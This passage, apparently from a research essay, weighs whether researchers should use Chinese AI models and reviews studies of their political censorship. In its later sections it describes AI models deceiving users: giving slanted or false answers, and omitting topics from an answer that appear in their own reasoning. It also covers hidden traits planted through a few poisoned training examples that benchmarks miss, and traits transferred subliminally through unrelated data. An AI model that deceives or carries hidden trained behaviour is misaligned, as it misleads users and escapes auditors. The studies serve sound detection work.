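Many signers also stood to gain. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that Replit, which sells programming tools built on other companies' models, benefits from cheaper ones, and that OpenAI may fear government control over which models companies can offer. Dismissing the signers' arguments for that reason would be another genetic fallacy, but what they stood to gain is a good reason to look for independent evidence before accepting their factual claims, such as that openness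 makes models safer.

Anthropic, which develops closed models and so has an interest in the matter, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. But he opposed a ban on open weights, and Anthropic wants safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The former official writing in Just Security likewise proposes the same standards for American and foreign models, but doubts that any Chinese model would come close to meeting them. So some people who strongly distrust Chinese models also support testing them by the same standards as others.

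Some of the models' Chinese defenders distrust outside testing. *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Wang Shouyang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two members of his team. Wang's team calls third-party security tests followed by published risk reports "a typical tactic for manufacturing a chilling effect". They have some grounds for suspicion, because Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had publicly recommended that agencies issue guidance to create fear, uncertainty and doubt about Chinese models. But people can't judge models by their behaviour unless outsiders test it. The proper response to a biased test is therefore to run a better one, whereas Wang's team objects to the whole practice.

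### Fairness and the need to study widely used models

Avoiding Chinese models is much harder for some researchers than for others. A well-funded laboratory can pay for a closed American model or train a small one itself, while a group with little money depends on whatever it can download and run. Access can also depend on the research topic. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers studying cyber defence, but that academics studying offensive capabilities find such access much harder to get.

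For researchers outside the United States and China, every leading model may be foreign. Someone in Nairobi or São Paulo has reason to care about the difference between a democracy and a one-party state, but less reason to count on access to American models. In June 2026, the US government effectively forced Anthropic to take its two most advanced models off the market for a time. Researchers abroad had no say in that decision, but a model they had already downloaded and ran locally would have kept working.

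Merton's universalism covered scientific careers as well as claims, and he thought science suffered when anything but competence decided who could take part. A rule against "Chinese models" could also harm people by encouraging suspicion of Chinese students and colleagues who recommend or help to build them. This concern is speculative, but there is a precedent for similar suspicion. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was meant to stop economic espionage but led to prosecutions of academics, several of which collapsed. A laboratory can reduce the risk by basing its rule on a government's legal control over a developer, which does not depend on a colleague's nationality.

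The last argument of this kind is that somebody has to study the models people use. In August 2026, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites. If researchers avoided them, the public would know less about their censorship, security and failures. This is a strong reason to exempt research *about* Chinese models from any rule against them, but it doesn't apply to a sociologist who wants to sort interview transcripts and could use another model just as well.

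### What testing can miss

The main objection is that people can test a model only where they think to look. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in American AI companies, explains that weights do not reveal what the developer removed from the training data or whether it added behaviour that appears only in response to a rare cue. Ordinary testing could miss such behaviour. Sequoia does not allege that any Chinese model contains it, but says that having the weights cannot prove its absence.

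Defenders of judging the model reply that this is true of every model. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can see all the training data for GPT or Claude, and outsiders can examine those models even less than Qwen. The signers of the industry letter also warn that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

The reply shows that testing has limits everywhere, but the remaining risk may still differ between groups of developers. Suppose that a proportion *p* of a group's models have a hidden fault, and that testing catches the fault with probability *s* and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a model has the fault despite passing is then *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*). If *p* is 10 percent for one group and 2 percent for another, and tests catch nine faults in ten, the remaining risks are about 1.1 and 0.2 percent. If tests catch only one fault in five, they are about 8.2 and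 1.6 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model's origin matters less when testing is good, though it still matters.

How much a model's origin should count depends on the kind of fault. Chinese law gives researchers a reason to expect political slant in Chinese models, so they can test for it directly. Deliberately hidden behaviour is much harder to find, and there is much less evidence about which developers, in any country, are likely to have built it in.

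## The case for choosing by openness, whoever the developer is

Testing can miss whatever nobody thought to look for, and a developer's country is weak evidence of what a particular model contains. A third group of researchers therefore cares most about how much the developer has disclosed. They consider a study weak if its readers cannot tell which model produced the results, how it was trained, or whether anyone can run it again. GPT and Claude do at least as badly as Qwen by this standard, because their developers withhold the weights as well as the training data. These researchers conclude that a study should use the most open model that can answer its question, whoever made it.

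Researchers have already lost access to models that many papers used. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34 percent used at least one that the company had shut down by June 2026. In 1,348 papers, all the closed models used from these companies had been shut down. Researchers share the blame, since only 14 percent of their references to these models gave the exact version.

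Governments can cut off access too. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models for foreigners only, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable them for Americans as well to comply.

### Three problems with closed models

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the argument. It describes three problems for research that draws general conclusions about how models behave.

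The *versioning problem* is that a closed model may change between experiments. A result from March is weak evidence of how the model behaves in June if the company has updated it since, and companies do not always announce updates. In one test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60 percent between their March and June 2023 versions. Researchers can avoid this problem by downloading a model's weights, although differences in hardware and software can still alter the results slightly.

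A chatbot contains more than a language model. It may also have hidden instructions, filters, a web search and a calculator. If it does well at arithmetic, a researcher cannot tell whether the model or the calculator produced the answers. This is the *credit assignment problem*, and a researcher who has the weights can avoid it by running the model alone.

The *information restriction problem* is that closed models usually return only text, while many measurements need the probabilities behind it. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. A model with some grasp of the physical world should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if its first choice is another word. A researcher who gets only text has to ask the model which word fits better, and the result depends partly on how well the model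 answers questions. Asking the model to state its probabilities doesn't help, because the numbers it writes may not match the ones it computes.

### Matching the model to the question

How much these problems matter depends on what the researcher wants to show. Michaelov and colleagues match six aims to the two kinds of model:

| Aim of the study | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
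|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Generate solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure a model's behaviour | Only if the researcher can solve the versioning problem | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if the researcher can solve the versioning and credit assignment problems | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only if the researcher can solve all three problems | Yes |
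| Explain behaviour from a model's internal workings | No | Sometimes, but it may also take training data or code |

A mathematician can use a closed model to find a proof, because the proof can be checked without the model. Michaelov and colleagues also accept closed models in studies of how chatbots affect the public, since those are the products people use.

They propose a checklist of three questions for authors. Do the main claims depend on the model behaving similarly in future? If so, have the authors identified a stable system that others can obtain? And do they know enough about the model to support the claims? Authors who answer no to the second question have to justify their choice of model. None of the questions concerns the developer's country or funding.

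The framework applies less to research that uses a model only as a tool. A sociologist who sorts interview transcripts with GPT is making a claim about the people interviewed, and can check a sample of the sorting by hand. The versioning problem still affects anyone who wants to repeat the work.

### An example: explaining a moral judgment

Suppose a model says that a woman should not report her brother to the police for theft, and a researcher wants to know why. The model's answer could come from stories about family loyalty in the pretraining text, from later training on graded answers, or from a hidden instruction to be careful about legal matters.

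With a closed chatbot, the researcher can replace the brother with a stranger and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the relationship matters to the chatbot's answer, at least at the time of the test. But the researcher cannot rule out that the hidden instruction, or an update halfway through the experiment, contributed to the change.

With an open-weight model such as Qwen3-8B, the researcher can run the weights without hidden instructions and measure how strongly the model favors each answer. For a yes-or-no question, a suitable measure is *d* = log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no). Suppose *d* is −1 for the brother and +2 for the stranger. "No" is then about 2.7 times as likely as "yes" for the brother, while "yes" is about 7.4 times as likely as "no" for the stranger. The researcher can repeat the measurement on the pretrained version of the model, before Alibaba trained it to answer questions.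 If the difference is already there, it did not begin with the later training. This comparison isn't possible for some larger Qwen3 models, because Alibaba did not release their pretrained versions.

Only a fully open model, such as Olmo, lets the researcher look for the source of the difference in the pretraining text. The researcher can search that text for similar dilemmas and use copies of the model saved during training to see when the difference appeared. With enough computing power, the researcher can also train a small model without the suspected passages.

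Searching the training text can also show whether the model has memorised the dilemma. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, point out that some of the material in ETHICS, a test of moral judgment, comes from Reddit, which is also a common source of training text.

According to the table, open weights are enough to explain behaviour from outputs, but the checklist also requires enough information, including about training data, to rule out other explanations. The checklist is the better guide for this study, because Qwen's weights can show that the relationship matters and roughly when the effect arose, but not which texts caused it.

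### What this means for Chinese models

Judged by openness, a downloaded Qwen model is usually better for research than GPT or Claude, even though Chinese law regulates its output. It is worse than Olmo and about level with Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developers, like Qwen's, withhold their training data.

The preference for open models already affects which models researchers use. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, a 2025 study of models that interpret video, follows published advice that political scientists should prefer open-weight models, and one of the two it uses is Qwen. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, found that Chinese models made up about 60 percent of the open-weight choices in 2026 papers that relied on a single model family. Use of Llama and Mistral fell that year, so Dunivin doubts that the growth in open-weight use reflects a general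 commitment to open science.

A model's origin can still matter under this standard, as information about its training. If the law required the developer to promote official values, that requirement could explain a moral judgment the model makes, and the researcher in the example would have to consider it. The same goes for an American company's published rules on how its model should behave.

### Is secret training data the root of the distrust?

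Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), thinks that secrecy about training data explains much of the distrust of Chinese models. In May 2025, he reported in Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* that many Western companies refused to use Qwen and DeepSeek even on their own machines. They worried about the outputs, such as code with hidden security flaws or text that subtly reflected Chinese values, rather than about leaked data.

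Lambert thought the models were very likely safe, but that their developers could not fully convince these companies of that without releasing the training data. He admitted that his evidence about the companies was hearsay and that he was biased because Olmo stood to gain.

Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though. Meta and Google do not publish the training data for Llama and Gemma either, and Lambert says companies hesitate over those models because of their restrictive licences. Companies seem to distrust secret data mainly when they already distrust the developer or its government. Publishing the data would still help to answer their suspicions.

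Lambert's practical answer was to build American alternatives. Price (2025), in *Nathan Lambert's ATOM Project Seeks American Open Source AI Models*, describes the first version, the American DeepSeek Project, which called for a fully open American model as good as the leading public models within two years. Lambert relaunched it in August 2025 as the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models. Its founding text, Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, calls for at least one American laboratory with more than 10,000 leading-edge graphics processors to train open models and, ideally, release their training data, code and intermediate copies.

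The ATOM Project is about both openness and nationality, but it selects models by nationality. Its founding text argues mainly from American leadership in research, market share and security. The list of promising developers it added in November 2025, in *Towards fully open models for US research & industry*, contains only models pretrained by American organisations. The list includes Gemma and gpt-oss, which are not fully open, but leaves out the French company Mistral. It classes the Institute of Foundation Models, which has released fully open models, as "unclear" because the institute is in the United States but marketed a release as the "UAE DeepSeek". Someone who cared only about openness would have no reason to hesitate over the institute's nationality, and would be just as happy with Apertus, a fully open Swiss model.

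The US government has since begun funding open models. In August 2025, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded $152 million to a project led by Ai2 to build open AI for science (Ai2, 2025). A researcher who asks about state funding should ask about this award too, although any influence is easier to find because Ai2 publishes its data and code.

### What reviewers can ask for

Researchers often use closed models because they expect reviewers to demand a comparison with the best-known system. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main language-processing conferences, tells reviewers that such a request is reasonable only if it "directly bears on the claim the authors are making". It also warns that comparisons with closed models may be meaningless because so little is known about them and their training data may have included the test questions. Authors may still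 use closed models, but they have to explain why those models suit their claims.

Some people want to go further. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, a 2025 study of reproducibility, recommends that studies of closed models include at least one open model for comparison. Michaelov and colleagues would let reviewers reject a paper that fails to deal with the problems of closed models. Dong and colleagues also want authors to report exact versions and plan for a model's retirement, but they do not think reviewers should reject papers on these grounds, because they worry about the burden on researchers with few resources. That burden is a good reason to start with disclosure.

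### The case for small open models

Stoltz and colleagues advise social scientists to start with a small, open model and check its output on their own material. A small model uses less energy, and more people can repeat a study if the model runs on ordinary equipment. The memory a model needs is roughly the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one. A consumer graphics card can hold 2 to 3 billion parameters at 32 bits each, or 16 to 24 billion if the researcher rounds them to 4 bits, though rounding may reduce quality.

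In the humanities, *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, a 2026 linguistics study, similarly recommends that universities host open-weight models themselves, as a more sustainable investment than paying for access to commercial ones. But hosting a model means buying and maintaining the machines, so a department without technical staff may find a closed model much easier to use.

### How much ability does openness cost?

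The most obvious objection is that the most open models are not the most capable. In November 2025, the ATOM Project called Olmo 3 32B Think the best fully open language model ever made. It had 32 billion parameters, while the leading open-weight models had hundreds of billions. Stoltz and colleagues doubt that non-profits on their own can outpace companies at training models, given the cost.

Even open-weight models are sometimes far behind closed ones. In *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?*, a 2026 test of working directly with other models' weights, the best closed model scored 51.0 and the best open one 7.5, though the open one had only 27 billion parameters. But *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, a 2026 cybersecurity study, found that open-weight models led or tied on most of its measures, and that the best open-weight and closed models differed by at most 0.04 on each. Neither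 result shows how a fully open model would do.

For many studies, the gap doesn't matter. A researcher can label a few hundred documents by hand and check whether a small open model's labels match closely enough. If they do, a stronger model is unnecessary. But if the study concerns an ability that only the newest closed models have, the researcher cannot use Olmo instead, and results from Olmo may not apply to the models most people use.

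### What disclosure leaves unsettled

A fully open model can still have bad values. A government could remove every critical account of its history from a collection of text, train a model on what was left and publish everything. Outsiders would have a much better chance of discovering the censorship, but the model would be no less censored. Openness also does not address objections to supporting a government-funded developer, however honest its documentation.

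Few people can audit the data anyway. Stoltz and colleagues put the largest training collections at about 20 trillion tokens, and say that even the developers cannot be entirely sure what is in them. That is perhaps 15 trillion words, which would take one person over 100,000 years to read at 250 words a minute. Computer searches make an audit manageable if the auditor knows what to look for, such as a particular massacre or a test question. Missing material is harder to notice, because the auditor needs some idea of what should have been there.

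The Pile, a public collection of text used to train the fully open Pythia models, shows that disclosure is useful but may not last. Because the collection was public, critics could establish that it contained copyrighted books. EleutherAI, the non-profit that compiled it, no longer offers it for direct download, so Pythia's training is harder to inspect or repeat than when the models came out.

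## What tests find in Chinese models, and whether it survives retraining

Nearly every study of how Chinese models handle political subjects has found some censorship. Estimates of its extent range from almost none to almost total, partly because the studies count different things.

Refusals are the easiest form of censorship to count, because a computer can search for phrases such as "I cannot answer". A model can also answer but omit important facts, state something false, or present the government's position as the only one. The censorship can be in the model's weights or in filters on the developer's own service, and a downloaded copy does not include those filters.

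### Refusals and false answers

The fullest comparison of Chinese and foreign models is Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in PNAS Nexus in February 2026. They tested four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones (two versions of Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). They drew 145 questions about Chinese politics from three sources: events that censors had suppressed on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site in 2015. Most of the questions are simple requests to describe a person, event or law. Because a model's answers to the same question can vary, Pan and Xu asked each one in 100 separate conversations, though fewer with Ernie Bot.

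When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, followed by ethnic minorities and local protests, and it rarely refused to discuss Chinese leaders. Pan and Xu found a similar order in the other Chinese models.

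The evidence on false answers is weaker. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts, which for Gao Yu were that she is a journalist and was arrested. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at 8.3 percent, were no worse than the GPT models. A model may also get an obscure dissident wrong because it knows little about the person. The automatic scoring agreed with human judges only 83 percent of the time.

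Some of the inaccurate answers are hard to explain as ignorance. One disputed the question, replying that no official information showed Wei Jingsheng to be a democracy activist. Another, about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and said the government managed the internet "in accordance with the law". A third described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. The third could be the kind of invention language models often produce, but it would still mislead a reader.

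Pan and Xu also report that Chinese models gave shorter answers on average, even after they excluded refusals. This adds little, because much of the difference comes from GPT-4o's very long answers, and DeepSeek's answers were about as long as GPT-4's.

### Is regulation the cause?

Chinese models might refuse more for reasons unrelated to the law. Their developers may have fewer resources or different customers, and much of their training text comes from an already censored internet. Pan and Xu checked these explanations in two ways.

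First, they also asked every model except Ernie Bot the questions in English. If censored Chinese text were the whole explanation, the Chinese models should have done much better in English. All the models refused less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

They then looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions on subjects that people in China can discuss within limits, such as Mao Zedong, the charity law and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, and the gap with the American models shrank. A model that was generally weak or overcautious would have refused them too.

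The timing also fits, since the ChatGLM version tested refused least often of the four models and came out before China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. But ChatGLM began as a university project, which might also explain why it refused less.

Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and does not prove that regulation caused the censorship. Three of the four Chinese models in the study are from 2023, so the 60 percent figure describes a model that few researchers would choose now.

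*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026) tested ten models with a stronger design. It varied only the political subject of a request, or whether the request could help people act together. Refusal rates differed in both comparisons, so the difficulty of the questions is less likely to explain the results. The gap between political subjects appeared even among open-weight models. In Chinese, the models shifted from refusing towards deflecting, so counting only refusals would understate the restriction. The design still cannot show which stage of development produced the behaviour.

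### What the US government measured

CAISI, the US government's model-testing body, measured slant by checking how often models agreed with Communist Party narratives. In September 2025, it reported that three DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives as four American models. The rates were fairly low. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

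Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Kimi agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic, so a test only in English would have missed most of this agreement. Its Chinese score was similar to that of DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

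CAISI has a political interest in the outcome. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the DeepSeek results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI also reported that Kimi was relatively uncensored in English, which an office determined to find fault would be unlikely to report.

CAISI's later reports do not cover political content. Its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) covered capability and cost, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, covered capabilities, agent security and safeguards against misuse. Researchers considering either model have to find tests of political content elsewhere.

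### Slant in answers about other countries

The best evidence on more recent models comes from *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an experiment by CEIAS, a research institute in Slovakia. In April 2026, its author asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, first in English and then in Mandarin. An answer failed if material about China displaced much of the material about the country in question. For instance, when asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party.

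Questions about food, geography and most economic subjects caused no trouble. Those about human rights, political opposition and foreign policy often did, whether or not the country was friendly to China. On the ten most sensitive topics, the failure rates were:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

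These figures exclude questions about Taiwan, on which the models ranked differently. Qwen, which did best of the four in Mandarin, failed on 97.5 percent of the Taiwan questions. Even its answer about Taiwanese food began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. A researcher would therefore learn little from one overall score for political slant.

The experiment has weaknesses. Its author asked each question only once in each language, and Claude graded the answers. The questions went through OpenRouter, which passes them to different hosts that may add their own instructions. CEIAS therefore presents the results as what an OpenRouter user might see, which may differ from what the downloaded weights would produce.

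### Why one model can look free and another fully censored

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models on ten questions about Taiwan, asked in Chinese and English. All six Chinese models failed, but so did nine of the other eleven. To pass, a model needed ten acceptable answers in each language, so Llama 3.3 failed with nine in each. The scores are more useful than the pass/fail results. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek-R1 scored zero in both languages, while MiniMax M2, another Chinese model, scored five in Chinese and six in English, more than the French model Mistral Large 3.

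Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature. An answer counted as acceptable only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty, so the test measures agreement with one side of a dispute as well as knowledge of how Taiwan governs itself.

Ko also suggests that Chinese developers may aim propaganda at foreign readers, because DeepSeek Chat scored five in Chinese and one in English. The difference comes from four questions. Ko calculates a 0.046 probability of getting such a result by chance, but the statistical test used is unreliable for so few questions, and an exact calculation gives 0.125. CAISI and CEIAS used many more questions and found more slant in Chinese.

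QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is at the other extreme. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) gave it 10,030 English prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects, and it clearly refused only 13. They had chosen these prompts because DeepSeek-R1 censored every one and three American models did not classify them as harmful.

The contrast between R1 and QwQ is smaller than it looks. R1 refused outright only 2.7 percent of the time, on about 270 prompts. In the other cases of censorship, it gave a stock answer praising China or its official position. QwQ's count of 13 includes only clear refusals, so it does not rule out slanted answers. DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training, censored about 13 percent of the same prompts, again mostly with stock answers.

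The prompts were chosen because R1 censored them, so they can't be used to estimate how often it censors in general. Naseh and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions in each of 96 sensitive categories. R1 censored all 30 in 66 of the categories. But when they asked it to summarise or translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, they found no censorship. A historian who uses R1 to translate documents may therefore encounter much less censorship than one who asks it about historical events.

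Omission is harder to measure, but R1 makes it easier by writing out its reasoning before its answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 sensitive topics. Only 12 topics, or 1.9 percent, produced an error message or a blank reply. In another 72 cases, the reasoning mentioned the topic's keywords but the answer contained none of them. This never happened with 20 harmless topics. Keywords are a crude measure, since an answer can discuss a subject in other words. Still, counting only outright refusals would have missed most of the cases the study found.

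### Censorship in the weights and in the filters around them

Some of the censorship exists only on the developers' own services. Naseh and colleagues found that QwQ was much stricter on its official website than when they ran it themselves. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of 19 models from several countries, also attributed some blocking to the companies that served the models. Ten of the models handled its 50 factual claims critical of China much like other political content.

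DeepSeek-R1 is a more confusing case. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) compared the version on DeepSeek's service with a copy hosted by Amazon. The researchers asked both versions, and several other models, most of them Western, 100 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured its distance from the other models' answers. DeepSeek's version stood out clearly, but Amazon's did not. On sensitive questions about American politics, the two versions were almost indistinguishable.

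This suggests that the censorship came from DeepSeek's service, but Naseh and colleagues had found it in the downloadable model. Their choice of prompts can't fully explain the disagreement, because R1 also censored most of the newly written questions. Amazon may have formatted the prompts differently or used other settings, but neither team tested this. Researchers should therefore test the exact copy of the model they will use.

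Studies of the models' internals suggest that at least some of the censorship is in the weights. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) finds that both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 have a pattern of internal activity linked to agreement with the Chinese government.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) suggests that Alibaba added much of Qwen2.5's behaviour on sensitive Chinese politics after pretraining. The experiment trained the pretrained model to reproduce, on harmless prompts, the internal activity of the version that Alibaba had trained to answer questions. Afterwards, the two models matched on other subjects but differed sharply on sensitive Chinese politics. The same procedure with Llama 2 produced no such difference. The timing matters to anyone who builds on Qwen and can choose which version to start from.

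### What derivative models inherit

Many researchers use a model that someone else has retrained. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) tested four Japanese models built on Qwen, along with 17 Chinese models and four versions of Llama. They asked each model 300 questions in Chinese from a test collection published by a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University. They searched the answers for phrases that express refusal or reservation, such as "sorry" or "as an AI language model".

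The Chinese models avoided 40.7 percent of the questions on average, compared with 5.8 percent for the Llama models. Two of the Japanese models avoided none, one avoided 11 percent and one 35.7 percent.

These percentages are weak evidence of censorship by themselves. Some of the questions ask for help with wrongdoing, such as using false information to win support for Uyghur independence, and a model might refuse those for ordinary safety reasons. One version of Llama 2 avoided 21.3 percent of the questions, a higher share than three of the four Japanese models avoided.

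The answers themselves are more convincing. One Japanese model said that Taiwan is "an inseparable part of China", and another called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". A Japanese company is unlikely to have added these statements. But Ito and Takaguchi asked their questions in Chinese, so Japanese users, who would normally write in Japanese, may see fewer such answers.

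It is unclear why two of the models came out clean, since all four had received further training on Japanese text. Their developers may have started from the pretrained Qwen rather than the version trained to answer questions. Ito and Takaguchi do not name the four models, so outsiders can't check.

A July 2026 experiment by CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds customised models, seems to point the other way. CTGT distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash into a model for financial reasoning, then compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one prompt about China and a similar one that did not mention it, which helped separate censorship from general caution. AI models from four American laboratories judged the answers.

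CTGT's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* describes a new model made by training OpenAI's gpt-oss, an American model, on DeepSeek's outputs. DeepSeek refused to discuss or whitewashed many of the Chinese subjects in the tests, but the new model did not. CTGT reports that DeepSeek's answers to sensitive questions were seven standard deviations from what the company expected, while the new model behaved like the original gpt-oss.

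As Albergotti notes, CTGT tested only one pairing of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. The company also has an interest in the result. It wants to sell to banks and other regulated firms, which have hesitated to use models derived from Chinese ones, partly because they fear inherited censorship. CTGT says the models it sells do not use Chinese ones, but it would gain if those fears faded.

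The two findings are compatible, because the models had different starting points. The Japanese companies began with Qwen's weights and altered them. CTGT began with American weights and added DeepSeek's answers about finance. Other experiments suggest that a model's starting weights matter, and so does whether the new training data contains political answers:

| Experiment | Starting weights | New training data | Result |
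|---|---|---|---|
| Ito and Takaguchi | Qwen | Mostly Japanese text | Two of four models still avoided some questions |
| CTGT | gpt-oss | DeepSeek's financial reasoning | No censorship detected |
| Naseh and colleagues, on six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 | Qwen or Llama | About 800,000 examples | 0.15 to 0.30% of R1's censored prompts still censored |
| Naseh and colleagues, on a model they trained | Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 reasoning examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan | 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan censored |
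| Arbabi and Kerschbaum | Llama 3.1 8B | Answers about China from R1 and Claude | More slant as R1's share rose |

The most worrying result here comes from the 30 answers about Taiwan, which made up about 3 percent of the training examples. The model's scores in mathematics and science hardly changed, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the censorship, which also spread to other political subjects. Arbabi and Kerschbaum show that starting from an American model offers no protection if the new training data contains censored answers.

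A laboratory that distils a Chinese model can therefore reduce the risk by removing political material from the data. The Japanese models are the closer comparison for a product such as Cursor's Composer 2, which started from Kimi's weights. Filtering the new data would not remove what was already in those weights.

### Can hidden traits pass through harmless data?

Removing political material might not be enough if a trait can pass through unrelated data. Researchers call such transfer *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on those numbers. The numbers contained no references to cats, but the student sometimes showed a preference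 for cats too.

The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same base model. To see why, suppose both start with weights θ, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. On any input *x*, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. A small training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this change and Δ is η‖*J*Δ‖², which is never negative.

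So even when *x* has nothing to do with cats, training never moves the student away from the teacher's overall change and usually moves it closer, though it may not move far enough for the trait to appear. If the student starts from different weights, its sensitivities are different and the argument no longer holds.

The Japanese models started with Qwen's weights and kept some of what was already in them, so subliminal learning isn't needed to explain them. The mathematics predicts CTGT's result, because DeepSeek and gpt-oss have different bases. The same is true of the Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The difference in starting weights is enough to explain the contrast with the Japanese models.

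CTGT's experiment therefore does not show that distillation is always safe. A harder test would be to distil a censored Qwen model into the pretrained version of the same model, using only mathematics problems. If the student began to recite the Chinese government's positions on Taiwan, laboratories could not rely on filtering the data.

The strength of the effect is also uncertain. In June, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* that nobody had systematically measured it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* links the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the original weights unchanged.

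The kind of data may matter as well. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) discusses biases that pass from teacher to student through unrelated data when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. The signal then lies entirely in the probabilities, so reading the training text would not reveal it.

### Removing censorship on purpose

The best-known attempt to remove a Chinese model's censorship is R1 1776, which the American search company Perplexity released in early 2025. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages and used these to retrain DeepSeek-R1. The retrained model kept R1's scores on standard reasoning tests. Newer models have since overtaken it, but it remains a useful example because outsiders examined it.

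Naseh and colleagues gave R1 1776 all 10,030 prompts that the original R1 had censored, and found no refusals or stock answers. For 600 of those prompts, they compared its answers with uncensored ones they had obtained from the original. GPT-4.1 judged the original's answer more accurate in 58 percent of cases, and OpenAI's o3 in 62.5 percent.

R1 1776, for example, described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a pro-democracy manifesto. GPT-4.1 judged both claims false. The comparison relies on AI judges, and Naseh and colleagues were promoting their own method of bypassing the censorship. But it suggests that a model can stop refusing to answer questions without becoming reliable.

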